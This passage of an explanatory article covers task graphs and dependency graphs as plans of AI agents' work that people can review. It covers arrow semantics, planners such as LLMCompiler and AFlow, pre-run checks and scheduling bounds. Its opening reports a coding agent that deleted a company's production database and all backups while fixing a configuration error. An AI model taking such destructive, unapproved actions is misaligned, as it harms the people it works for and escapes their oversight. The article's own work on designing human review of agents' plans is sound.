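# Task graphs and dependency graphs as reviewable plans of AI agents' work

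## What is a task graph, and what do its arrows mean?

A task graph is a plan of work drawn as a diagram, with arrows between the steps to show which depend on which. Engineers have planned construction projects with such diagrams since the 1950s, and developers now use them for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model selects and orders the actions. Many of those actions are tool calls, which are requests by the model for outside software to do something, such as run a search or delete a file. A workflow engine is software that runs the steps of a task graph in the permitted order and records what happened.

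A person or program reviewing a plan before it runs must decide from the written plan alone whether it should run. Dantas and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after execution. For some actions, only a check beforehand comes early enough. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that, while trying to fix a configuration error, wiped a company's production database and every backup in seconds. The agent's credential gave it too many rights, and the workflow did not require a person to confirm the deletion. The company recovered its data from an internal snapshot that the agent had no information about. A reviewer can find a missing confirmation step in advance if the plan shows which steps must come before others.

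Plans of this kind go back to critical-path planning, which the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand Univac began developing together in December 1956, according to Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) in *The origins of CPM*. The US Navy put a team to work on its own planning network at almost the same time, according to *Project network models past, present, and future*. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, separated planning, which settles what the jobs are and what order they must come in, from scheduling, which adds times and costs. For each job, their planners asked what immediately precedes it, what immediately follows it, and what can be done at the same time. They handled projects of up to 1,600 jobs this way. Feldman (1978), in *Make*, applied the idea to software. A text file lists, for each part of a program, the files it depends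 on and the commands that produce it, and Make runs only the commands that a change has made necessary. With the option "-n", it prints those commands without running them, so they can be reviewed first. Data engineers later adopted the same kind of graph for pipelines that move and transform data, with engines such as Apache Airflow. Agent frameworks came last, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey many of them in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*. In some, a developer draws the graph once for many runs, while in others the agent writes a new graph for each request. For example, Strands Agents' *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern* describes a tool that runs whatever acyclic graph the agent supplies in its tool call.

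### Graphs, cycles and orders

*Digraphs and DAGs* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), lecture notes for an MIT course, defines a directed graph as a pair G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E ⊆ V × V is a set of directed edges. The edge (u, v) is an arrow from u to v. A node v is reachable from u if a chain of arrows leads from u to v. A cycle is a chain of at least one arrow that returns to its starting node and visits no other node twice. An arrow from a node to itself is therefore a cycle, and so are two arrows that join a pair of nodes in opposite directions.

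A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a directed graph with no cycles. A topological order of a DAG is a list of all its nodes in which each node comes before every other node reachable from it. Every finite DAG has at least one. To construct one, we choose a node that no arrow enters, add it to the end of the list, remove it and its arrows from the graph, and repeat until no nodes are left. There is always such a node to choose, because walking backwards along the arrows of a finite graph without cycles eventually leads to a node that no arrow enters.

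### An example: closing a customer's account

Suppose that a company's agent has to close a customer's account. The job has six steps.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A tool call reads the customer's record | 2 | – |
| Export | A tool call saves a copy of the customer's data | 6 | Fetch |
| Refund | A tool call books a refund of the remaining balance | 3 | Fetch |
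| Approve | A manager looks at the refund and approves the closure | 10 | Refund |
| Delete | A tool call erases the record | 1 | Export, Approve |
| Confirm | A model call writes to the customer that the account is closed | 1 | Delete |

Written out, the arrows are fetch → export, fetch → refund, refund → approve, export → delete, approve → delete and delete → confirm. No chain of them returns to its start, so the graph is a DAG. It has three topological orders. Fetch always comes first, delete and confirm always come last, and refund precedes approve, but export can stand before refund, between refund and approve, or after approve. Note that two steps can have a fixed order without an arrow between them. Nothing connects refund directly to delete, yet refund comes first in all three orders, by way of the approval. (The minutes matter for the running time of the whole job, a separate calculation.)

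### Data edges and control edges

An arrow in a task graph can be a data edge or a control edge. A data edge passes one step's output to another step as input. A control edge sets the order of two steps, or hands over control, without passing data. In the example, fetch → export and fetch → refund are data edges because both later steps use the record that fetch read. Refund → approve is also a data edge because the manager has to see the amount. The other three are control edges. Delete, for instance, uses only the customer's number from the original request, not the exported file, but it has to come after export because deletion would leave nothing to copy.

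For a reviewer, the two kinds differ most when an arrow is missing. Without fetch → refund, the refund step has no balance to work with, and the fault will probably show on the first run. If approve → delete is missing, every step still has all its inputs, so the run finishes and looks normal but erases the record whatever the manager decided. A program that drew the graph by matching outputs to inputs would find the three data edges and miss the other three, including approve → delete.

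Some formats use separate edges for control flow and data flow. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025), a common format for describing agents across frameworks, defines control-flow edges that show the path execution takes and data-flow edges that connect outputs to inputs. *AgentFlow* (2026), a method for analysing the source code of agent programs, builds separate control and data graphs over the same nodes. Chen and colleagues use six kinds of edge, including data and control. Other descriptions use one kind of edge for both. In *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025), an edge typically means that one node needs another's output, and control signals count as output. In LangGraph, LangChain's widely used framework, the arrows determine only what runs next, and data passes through a store that all steps share. One LangGraph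 command can both write a value to that store and name the next step, so *AgentFlow* has to include it in both graphs.

### Two readings of an arrow

Feldman wrote in 1978 that the most common difficulties with Make arose from its "specific meaning of dependency". If a source file x.c includes a file called defs, the compiled file x.o depends on defs but x.c does not, because when defs changes, x.o must be rebuilt and x.c needs no work. The problem is worse in agent graphs, because two readings of the arrow are in common use and the drawing looks the same under both.

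Under the first reading, waits-for-all, a step starts only when every step with an arrow into it has finished. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Directed Acyclic Graphs & Scheduling* (2015) gives the example of university courses, where a student must complete all of a subject's prerequisites, and the prerequisites of those, before taking it. Kelley and Walker assumed the same rule in critical-path planning, where each job must be complete before any of its successors begins.

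In the second reading, may-go-next, an arrow shows one possible next step, and a run follows some of the arrows. Flowcharts work this way, and so do state machines, which Abel and colleagues also present as directed graphs, with states as nodes and transitions as arrows. The control-flow edges of Amini and colleagues fit this reading because the choice among several transitions is made at run time. The arrows in LangChain's *Graph API* fit it too, since they are fixed or conditional transitions to the next node.

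If the arrows in the account-closing graph mean "waits for all", all six steps run, and delete cannot start until both the export and the approval have finished. If they mean "may go next", a run that follows a single path always skips one of those two steps. There are only two such paths. The first is fetch, export, delete, confirm, which deletes the data without a manager's approval. The second is fetch, refund, approve, delete, confirm, which includes the approval but deletes the data without exporting a copy.

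Real engines can also fall in between, following every arrow out of a step and starting the next step at the first arrival. By LangChain's account, LangGraph works in rounds called super-steps, and a node becomes active when input reaches it on an incoming edge. With plain edges, that rule would run the account-closing graph as follows:

1. Fetch.
2. Export and refund.
3. Approve and delete.
4. Confirm, and delete a second time.
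5. Confirm a second time.

The record would disappear in the same round in which the manager gets the request, and the customer would receive two messages. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think*, a developer's blog post, shows a step running twice in a small graph whose branches differ in length. It fixes this by declaring the two incoming arrows together as one "join edge", which makes the step wait for both. LangChain's *Defer node execution* describes another fix, a setting that delays the step until all pending tasks have finished. Both safeguards are small details in the code, and a reviewer who sees only boxes and arrows would have no reason to ask about them.

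An arrow's meaning can differ even within one product. In the Python version of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, a step starts by default when any one of the steps before it completes. In the kit's versions for other programming languages, the step waits for all of them. If a team copied the account-closing graph from TypeScript to Python with the same arrows, the approval would no longer work as a safeguard. Python developers can restore the safeguard by adding a condition to each incoming arrow that checks whether all the required steps have completed.

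A reviewer therefore needs the engine's starting rule along with the graph. Chen and colleagues include this rule in their checking program's input, which labels each workflow with how its engine schedules steps. For engines that work in rounds, one of their checks flags a step if two control edges enter it from steps that could run in parallel, those two steps lie at different distances from the start, and nothing makes the step wait for both. Delete meets these conditions, since export is one arrow away from fetch and approve is two. *Lean4Agent* (2026) instead puts the meaning into the arrow itself, with separate types for sequence, branch, loop, fork and join.

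The two readings also treat cycles differently. Suppose the manager may send a refund back for correction, and somebody adds an arrow from approve to refund. If arrows mean "waits for all", refund now waits for approve while approve waits for refund, and neither ever starts. If they mean "may go next", the new arrow creates an ordinary loop. This is why the waits-for-all reading is used with DAGs, whereas frameworks built on the other reading usually allow cycles. In the account-closing graph, arrows mean "waits for all".

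### The same job as prose and as a transcript

A prose plan for the job might read: "Fetch the customer's record, export the data and book the refund, get the manager's approval, then delete the record and confirm." A reader can check that the steps are sensible and that none is missing, and prose has room for reasons and exceptions, such as what to do if the customer owes money. But a reader can't tell from this sentence whether the approval must wait for the export. Dantas and colleagues warn that a fluent plan can still break a rule about order, such as one requiring authentication before access to data. The graph shows that approval must wait for the refund but not for the export, and that nothing may delete the record until both branches are done.

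A chat transcript records the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, so it exists only once the agent has acted. It is the best of the three for checking what happened, such as which record the agent deleted, what amount it refunded and what the manager replied. It is much weaker at showing dependencies. If the export appears before the approval, the reader can tell that it came first but not whether it had to. *GRADE* (2026) therefore represents an agent's run in two layers, one for the order in which steps ran and one for what each step relied on.

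Many agents have no task graph. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, examined 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use a loop, in which the model reads everything so far and picks the next step. In a loop, the rule that deletion must wait for approval exists only in the text the model reads, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The model can also revise its plan midway, and then nobody can reconstruct which plan governed which action. Wei proposes fixing the plan as a DAG that changes only when the system issues a new version. The design has not yet been implemented or tested, and Wei grants that it suits tasks whose dependencies somebody can state in advance.

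## How does an agent turn a request into a graph of tool calls?

An agent that works in a loop, picking its tool calls one at a time, leaves no graph to review before the run. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, LLMCompiler, in which a model first lists the tool calls a request needs and marks which calls use the results of which others. Ordinary software then runs the calls in an order that respects these dependencies.

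Their example is the question of how much Microsoft's market capitalisation, the total value of its shares, would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner, a language model, receives the question, a description of every available tool and, optionally, some example plans. It replies with a numbered list of tasks, roughly like this:

```
1. search("Microsoft market cap")
2. search("Apple market cap")
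3. math("$1 / $2")
4. finish()
```

The placeholders $1 and $2 stand for the results of tasks 1 and 2, which are both searches. Each placeholder also defines an arrow in the graph. Task 3 contains both placeholders, so it depends on both searches, which don't depend on any other task.

The list goes to a task fetching unit, a simple queue that needs no model. It releases every task whose inputs are ready, so both searches start at once. When both figures arrive, it substitutes them for $1 and $2 and releases the division. An executor runs the released tasks, in parallel where it can. The tools may be calculators, search engines or other agents. Finally, a model call known as the joiner uses the results to either answer the user or request a new plan from the planner.

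An agent needs a new plan when later steps depend on something it doesn't know yet. One test question was which government position a film's lead actress had held. The agent's first plan was to search for the actress, and it needed her name before it could make a second plan to search for her career. Someone approving the first plan would not have seen the second.

This notation has only data edges, which would be dangerous in the account-closing job. Delete would have no data edge into it, so its line would contain no placeholder and the fetching unit would release it immediately, alongside fetch. A developer can prevent this by defining the delete tool to take the export's result and the manager's decision as arguments. The planner then has to write $2 and $4 on that line, and a program can reject a plan that omits either.

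LLMCompiler can also start each task as soon as the planner has written it and its inputs exist, without waiting for the rest of the plan. Kim and colleagues call this option streaming. It cut the average time on one set of questions from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds but saved less than 0.2 seconds on two others. A team that wants to approve the whole graph before the first call can't use streaming, so it loses the time saving and also has to wait for the reviewer to read the graph.

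LangChain published a streaming version as a LangGraph tutorial. The code assumes, according to its comments, that the model will write no cycles or references to later tasks, and nothing checks for them.

### Tests against step-by-step calling

In autumn 2023, Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, a widely used form of the agent loop. The table shows their results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for the first two tests and GPT-4 Turbo for the third.

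| Test | Work per question | Accuracy, ReAct → LLMCompiler | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (comparisons) | 2 independent searches | 62.5% → 62.0% | 7.1 → 4.0 | $5.00 → $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation | 8 independent searches | 72.5% → 77.1% | 20.5 → 5.5 | $20.46 → $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | Searches, then sums that use them | 89.1% → 89.4% | 35.9 → 16.7 | $480 → $103 |

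LLMCompiler cost less than ReAct because ReAct calls the model again after every tool result, each time with a longer history. To explain the time saved, Kim and colleagues write Pᵢ for the time to plan task i and Eᵢ for the time to run it. For independent tasks, a loop takes Σ(Pᵢ + Eᵢ), while LLMCompiler without streaming takes ΣPᵢ + max Eᵢ, so only the execution time shrinks. In the film test, planning and writing the final answer took 3.5 of the 5.5 seconds, which is largely why eight parallel searches made the system 3.7 times as fast rather than eight.

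LLMCompiler was more accurate on the film test mostly because it completed the lookups, not because it was faster. Without extra instructions, ReAct stopped before it had looked up all eight films in about 85% of cases, whereas LLMCompiler looked up all eight in 99%. A written plan commits the agent to its steps, which can also hurt. On under 3% of HotpotQA questions, ReAct did better because it tried another spelling after a failed search.

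On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct (26.7 seconds against 19.9 with GPT-4) but bought the right item more often (55.6% of cases against 35.2%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains depend on the workload. The models, prices and accuracies are long out of date, but the two formulas do not depend on the model. A plan with many slow, independent calls should therefore still save time, though one with a few quick calls may not.

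OpenAI had just released its own parallel function calling, which was nearly as fast on the simple tests. It plans only the calls that can start immediately, so a question with searches, sums and a comparison takes three rounds of planning. A reviewer would see one batch at a time and never the whole graph. (Wrong references by the planner caused only 3 of LLMCompiler's 36 failures on ParallelQA, but how accurately models draw arrows in general needs larger tests.)

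### Written by developers, generated by models or found by search

A developer who writes a graph in a framework such as LangGraph can have colleagues review it before release, like any other code, and that one review covers every later run. LlamaIndex helps with this because it can draw every possible path before a run and the path taken afterwards, according to its *Drawing a Workflow*.

A graph written by a developer can contain another graph that the agent generates. LangChain's version of LLMCompiler, for example, is a LangGraph graph with two nodes. The first plans and runs the tasks, and the second joins the results and can return to the first for a new plan. A reviewer could approve this outer graph without learning which tools will run or in what order.

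When a model generates the graph for each request, nobody can review it until the request arrives. The reviewer then has to be the user, someone on duty or a program, and the review covers only that run. In *What is the right way to dynamically create and run a graph?*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, one reply recommends a compromise in which the developer fixes the nodes and tools in advance and the planner only chooses among them, returning its choices as structured data. Colleagues can then vet each tool before release, and only the order of the steps remains to be checked at run time. The reply advises against letting a model write and run Python that builds the graph, because that is unsafe and hard to test.

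Graphs can also come from automated search. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, let a program look for a good workflow before deployment, using sample problems and a way to score the answers. The method is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of candidates and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each candidate is a complete workflow. In every round the program does the following:

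1. It picks one of the best workflows so far, or the blank template it started from.
2. It asks a language model to change that workflow, for example by adding a step or rewriting a prompt.
3. It runs the new workflow five times on the sample problems.
4. It records the score, and whether the change helped, for use in later rounds.

In step 1, the program picks workflow i with probability 0.2/n + 0.8 · exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max)), where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every candidate some chance of being picked, so that the search does not get stuck on a workflow that scored well early.

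With GPT-4o mini, the workflows found after at most 20 rounds of search averaged 80.3 points across six mathematics, coding and reading benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-designed method. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one 20-round search at about $44, which is cheap enough to repeat. Liu and colleagues point out that the running costs reported for AFlow do not include the cost of the search.

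A developer can read the winning workflow without time pressure, and one review covers a whole class of problems. However, the workflow is a Python script, not a graph. Zhang and colleagues chose code because a plain DAG needs extensions to express conditions and parallel work naturally. *FlowScout* (2026) instead searches over graphs whose nodes are model calls and tool calls and whose edges represent both control and data.

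The reviewer of a workflow found by search should look most closely at what the score did not measure. In one AFlow run, the search tried adding a step that reviewed and altered the answers, but accuracy fell and the winning workflow did not include the step. A manager's approval doesn't improve answers either, so a search could drop it unless the developer fixed it in place or made the score depend on it. Changing the model may also require a new search and a new review. When GPT-4o mini ran two workflows on a coding test, the one found with GPT-4o mini scored 94.7%, and the one found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%.

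### What a program can check before the run

*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that automatically checks each generated graph. A harness is the software around a model that organises its work. In this harness, a node is a whole assignment for a worker agent and may involve many tool calls. Each node specifies a written brief, the program that will run the worker (such as Claude Code or Codex), the capabilities the worker may use, and the tasks the node depends on.

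Before anything runs, the harness checks that:

- every node has its required fields and a unique identifier
- every dependency refers to a task that exists
- the graph contains no cycle and stays within a size limit
- the nodes use only permitted programs and capabilities

If a check fails, the planner receives an error message and revises the graph. LangChain's tutorial code, by comparison, would accept a graph that contains a cycle.

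These checks cover only the form of the graph, so the account-closing graph would pass even without the arrow from approve to delete. A second model judges whether the tasks cover the request and whether the results are good by comparing the workers' results with the original request. It can submit the result or order follow-up tasks, which go through the same checks, up to a fixed number of rounds. In a database task, this reviewer noticed that two columns of an otherwise correct result contained text where the request needed whole numbers, and a follow-up task fixed them. In another task, its keyboard and reboot tests disturbed a Windows desktop that had been working. Because the review happens after the work, it can lead a worker to correct a faulty query, but it can't prevent a record from being deleted.

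The harness passed 83 of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and scored 69.6 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. Both results beat the published scores that Joshi and colleagues list, but those scores came from systems with different budgets. In a fairer comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 53 of the health conversations both directly and through the harness, where Opus 4.8 sometimes took over. The harness raised the mean score by 19.9 points, but five conversations accounted for 12.8 of those points, and the median change was a loss of 1.5. Average cost rose from $0.29 to $2.13 per conversation, and average time rose from 0.6 to 6.8 minutes. With Opus 4.8 alone, the harness lowered the mean score by about a point.

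These results barely test task graphs. Across the four benchmarks in the main evaluation, 703 of 720 runs had a graph with a single node. The other 17 had two, and in 13 of those the system added the second node as a follow-up after the first had ended. The instructions favoured one worker wherever a task needed a consistent answer or changes to the same files. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that work with several independent parts would test coordination better. For most of these runs, a person reviewing the plan would have seen only one node, not the tool calls that the agent chose as it worked.

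*ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with geographic data, requires each node to specify the policy that governs it, how to validate its result and what to do if it fails, in addition to its inputs, outputs and required capability. As in Wei's proposal, the plan changes only through a new version of the graph, and the system records the reason for the change and keeps the old version.

### What users see and can change

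Some products now show the user a generated plan before running it. In CREAO, an agent platform, a user types a goal and receives a proposal with a name, a description, a list of phases and tasks, a cost estimate and a graph that connects the phases. Nothing runs until the user clicks "Approve". The user cannot edit the plan by hand, but can describe a change in words or send a new request. During the run, the user can pause or cancel the workflow, retry a failed task and open any task to read its tool calls.

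The plans in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are programs. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the model writes a JavaScript script for the task, and the script directs many smaller agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports tens to hundreds of these agents in a session. Anthropic notes that the user must first approve the workflow in a prompt that varies with the permission settings. According to Agentpedia, a third-party guide, the user can run the workflow, view the raw script or cancel. The default view shows only phases, so users have to read the code to learn the exact order. Users can also save a script in the project's files as a reusable command, according to Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*. Colleagues can then review it as they would a developer's workflow.

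Other tools let the user change the plan directly. In Solace's *Creating Workflows (Early Access)*, a builder turns a plain-language description into a graph on a canvas, and the user refines the graph before activating it. *Plover* (2026) presents an agent's plan for operating screens as an editable list of steps. Like a transcript, the list shows one order for the steps but not the dependencies between them.

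*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that gives users more control than any of these. The prototype shows the plan as a DAG whose edges are data dependencies. Each node is a card that lists the subtask, its assigned agent, and its inputs and outputs. Users can add, delete, merge and split nodes, redraw edges and reassign agents. They can also ask a model in natural language to revise the whole plan or a selected part.

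When a model rewrote the whole plan in response to a request in words, it also changed steps that the request did not concern, up to 2.7% of them on average, depending on the type of edit. A user who wants to be sure of the new plan therefore has to read all of it again. Letting the model change only the selected part left the other steps untouched, but the revised plans then led to the right answer to mathematics problems only 55% of the time, compared with 84% for full rewrites.

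He and colleagues also watched 13 people at an industrial research laboratory repair plans that could contain errors. Ten preferred to review the plan carefully before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their repairs. As the sessions went on and people tired, they checked less and accepted results that merely looked plausible. The participants used language models daily and knew they were in a study, so people who approve plans all day at work may well check less.

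## What does the graph reveal about order and parallel work?

The arrows in a task graph determine which steps must wait for others and which can overlap. A person who approves the graph approves every order the arrows allow, not only the one the agent uses. If the reviewer also knows roughly how long each step takes, they can quickly estimate the minimum time the whole job will need.

### Ordered and unordered pairs

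Under the waits-for-all reading, a DAG defines a partial order on its steps. Let a < b mean that a chain of arrows leads from a to b, so that a must finish before b starts. No step comes before itself, and if a < b and b < c, then a < c. The order is partial because two steps may have no chain between them in either direction. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents schedule tool calls, counts two such steps as concurrent.

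The six steps of the account-closing graph form 15 pairs. Arrows directly order six of these pairs, and longer chains order another seven. The remaining two, export with refund and export with approve, have no fixed order, so the graph has three topological orders.

For each pair of steps with no set order, a reviewer can ask whether the result would still be correct if either step went first or both ran at once. In this graph, the agent may copy the customer's data before the manager has agreed to close the account. If the company doesn't want that, the graph needs an arrow from approve to export.

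Checking pairs of steps is far less work than checking sequences. Ten steps with no arrows between them have 45 pairs but 3,628,800 possible sequences. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reconstruct task graphs from agents' logs in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*. They note that even counting the sequences a partial order permits is #P-complete. This means no known counting method stays fast for every large graph.

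Different graphs can define the same order. An extra arrow from refund to delete wouldn't change the order, because refund already comes before approve, and approve before delete. Removing every redundant arrow leaves the graph's transitive reduction, and a program can compare two versions of a plan by reducing both. But if someone later removed the approval step, only the extra arrow would keep the refund before the deletion.

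### Total work and the critical path

The total work, W, is the sum of the steps' durations, which is 23 minutes for the account-closing job. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, and C is its length. Here it runs through fetch, refund, approve, delete and confirm, so C = 2 + 3 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 17 minutes. The other chain, through export, takes 10 minutes.

The job takes at least C, however many workers there are, because the steps on that chain have to run one after another. (A worker is whatever carries out a step, such as a server process, another agent or a person.) Parallel work can therefore make the job at most W/C = 23/17, or about 1.35, times as fast as running one step at a time.

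*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, uses the critical path to find bottlenecks, since speeding up a step outside it doesn't shorten the run. Even if the export took no time, the job would still take 17 minutes. If the manager answered in two minutes instead of ten, that chain would take 9 minutes, but the job would take 10 because the chain through export would then be the longest.

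A reviewer can also work out how much time an extra safeguard would add. The arrow from approve to export would make the job wait for the manager before copying the data. All six steps would then form a single chain, and the job would take 23 minutes, six minutes longer than without the arrow.

Some engines make steps wait even when no arrow requires it. *GAP* (2025), a planning method for agents, sorts the steps into levels and finishes each level before starting the next. The export and the refund would share a level, so the manager would see the refund only after the export had finished, and the job would take 20 minutes. LangGraph's rounds cause the same delay.

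### A limited number of workers

The 17-minute figure applies if a worker is free whenever a step is ready. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied what happens when m identical workers share a fixed list of steps. A free worker takes the first step on the list that nobody has started and whose predecessors have all finished. It never waits for a more important step that is about to become ready. Wei notes that an engine that starts ready steps in topological order follows the same rule.

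Graham's argument limits the running time T to

T ≤ (W + (m − 1) · C) / m.

The proof starts with the step that finishes last and the latest moment before its start when some worker was idle. That worker would have taken the step if the step had been ready, so another step it depended on was still running. Repeating the argument from that earlier step builds a chain of dependent steps, one of which is running whenever any worker is idle. The chain lasts at most C, and at most m − 1 workers can be idle during it, so the total idle time is at most (m − 1) · C. Work and idle time add up to m · T, which gives the formula.

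For two workers, the upper limit is (23 + 17)/2 = 20 minutes. The job takes 17, whatever the order of the list, because no more than two steps are ever ready at once. One worker can export the data while the other handles the refund and approval. Graham's workers are interchangeable, so the manager's ten minutes take up one of the two workers' time. With m workers, this way of working never takes more than 2 − 1/m times as long as the best possible schedule, or 1.5 times for two workers.

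### When a simpler graph takes longer

Graham showed that removing a needless arrow, adding a worker, or making a step faster can lengthen a run instead of shortening it.

Suppose two workers prepare a market report from this list of tasks: download a dataset (3 minutes), back up old files (2 minutes), log in to a library (2 minutes), run searches 1, 2 and 3 (3 minutes each), and analyse the dataset (10 minutes). The analysis depends on the download, and each search depends on the login.

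| Change | Analysis starts at minute | Whole job takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 minutes |
| Remove the arrow from login to search 1 | 7 | 17 minutes |
| Add a third worker | 5 | 15 minutes |
| Shorten the backup to 1 minute | 6 | 16 minutes |

In the original graph, the searches are not ready when the download finishes, so the free worker starts the long analysis immediately. If a reviewer notices that search 1 works without a login and removes its arrow, the free worker takes search 1 instead, because it comes earlier in the list, and the analysis waits until minute 7. The other two changes also make searches ready sooner, with the same result.

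Moving the analysis to the top of the list brings the time back to 13 minutes in every case. A natural general rule is to start the ready step that heads the longest remaining chain, but Graham found that this rule has bad cases too. With many workers, it can produce a schedule almost twice as long as the best one. Under Graham's bound for two workers, removing arrows, shortening steps and reordering the list, even all together, can't make the job take more than 1.5 times as long as before. *Greed in Resource Scheduling* (1989) treats these anomalies as a source of unpredictability in real-time systems, where a late result can be as bad as a wrong one.

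The anomalies disappear when every ready step has a free worker, because the running time is then the length of the critical path. With fewer workers, anyone who simplifies a graph for speed should recalculate the time. They should also check that the dependency is unnecessary, because removing an arrow from a plan doesn't remove the actual prerequisite, as Liu and colleagues point out. Removing an arrow can only add permitted sequences, and in a new sequence the agent may delete a record before anybody has approved the deletion. Adding an arrow avoids this danger, provided it creates no cycle, because it permits no new sequences.

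### What an arrow leaves out

An arrow shows that one step comes after another, but not why. The later step may need the earlier one's output, a company rule may require the order, or the planner may just have listed the steps that way. Arrows drawn from logs are especially doubtful. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) draws an arrow wherever one step ended before another began, then removes the redundant ones. If an export happened to finish before an approval began, this method would make the approval depend on the export, even if the approval didn't need it.

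Li and colleagues instead compare many successful runs of the same task. If two steps appear in both orders, they probably don't depend on each other. If they always appear in the same order, the order may be required or a coincidence. Li and colleagues prefer extra arrows to missing ones, because a needless arrow only slows the work, whereas a missing one lets a step start too early. They therefore keep an arrow if its estimated probability is at least one third.

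The arrows also don't show how long each step takes. The 17 minutes came from the table of steps, and the durations of an agent's steps are hard to predict. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that tool calls lasted from milliseconds to hours.

Two unordered steps may also compete for the same machine, rate limit or person. If ten customers close their accounts at once, no arrow connects the ten approvals, but a single manager still needs 100 minutes to complete them. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) estimates that scoring research papers with five parallel workers is up to 4.3 times as fast as scoring them one by one. That estimate excludes queueing and the model provider's rate limits. A strict enough limit would cancel the gain without changing the graph.

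*PeakBench* measured this kind of competition on 300 workflows of tool calls. Starting every step as soon as its predecessors had finished took 8.62 seconds on average, compared with 15.19 for one step at a time, but it produced twice as much overload of the machine's memory, processor and other resources. A scheduling rule that knew what each step needed took 9.13 seconds and caused no more overload than running the steps singly. A reviewer who wants to know whether parallel steps will fit on one machine therefore needs those figures as well as the graph. Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, had already extended Graham's model in this direction. (Unordered steps can also interfere by changing the same data, which is a separate problem.)

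### How much parallelism agents' tasks contain

LLMCompiler was 3.7 times as fast as a loop on questions that consisted of eight independent searches. Everyday work looks much more sequential. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions, containing 432,510 tool calls, in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents made an average of 1.2 tool calls per model call, with a median of 1. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools, so running a few short calls in parallel would save little time.

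The figures below show how much parallelism the agents used, which may be less than the tasks allowed. On one set of 423 tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 sent three searches at once in 77% of its search turns, while Gemini 3 Flash sent more than one in 8%. In *E-Bench* (2026), models averaged from 1.8 to more than four tool calls per turn. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Grok 4.6 made several calls in 57% of the turns in which it used tools, against 10% or less for four other models, though Grok also ran in a different harness.

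Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, came closer to measuring how much parallel work the tasks themselves allow. They gave 233 desktop tasks to a planner with up to five workers and divided the total number of steps by the number on the critical path, which is W/C with every step counted as equally long. The ratio was about 1.1 for tasks they had classed as serial, and 2.19 and 2.28 for the two classes that can be split up. The dependencies in a task affected the ratio more than the kind of application did. Because they chose tasks to test parallel work, typical desktop work probably allows less parallelism.

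Counting steps can also overstate the time saved. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) used GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web pages, files and code. They found parallel structure in 49% of the easiest tasks, 71% of the middle group and 82% of the hardest. In the middle group, parallel work shortened the critical path from 5.7 steps to 3.3, but the running time fell only from 281 to 261 seconds. On a newer version of the test with a different model, the time fell from 681 to 244 seconds. Splitting the work more finely sometimes lowered accuracy. When the system made five attempts at each middle-group task, accuracy was 25% with fine splitting and 37% with moderate splitting.

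Coordination takes time too. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) compares one coding agent with a parallel team on programs whose modules each contained five bugs. By its estimates, the team was slower on four modules (3.5 minutes against 2.4) but 3.7 times as fast on 32. On eight modules, the team was 1.43 times as fast if checking the results took no time. With a one-minute check, the team's advantage almost disappeared, and with a five-minute check, the single agent was faster.

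## How accurately do language models draw the dependencies?

The order and running time worked out from a task graph are correct only if its arrows are correct. When a language model draws the arrows, researchers usually compare its graph with a reference graph that people have checked. The scoring methods count different things, and under some of them a harmless mistake and a dangerous one lower the score by almost the same amount.

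### Scores for steps and arrows

Precision is the share of the model's arrows that also appear in the reference graph. Recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model drew. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Researchers calculate the same numbers for the steps, so a plan has a node F1 for its steps and an edge F1 (or link F1) for its arrows.

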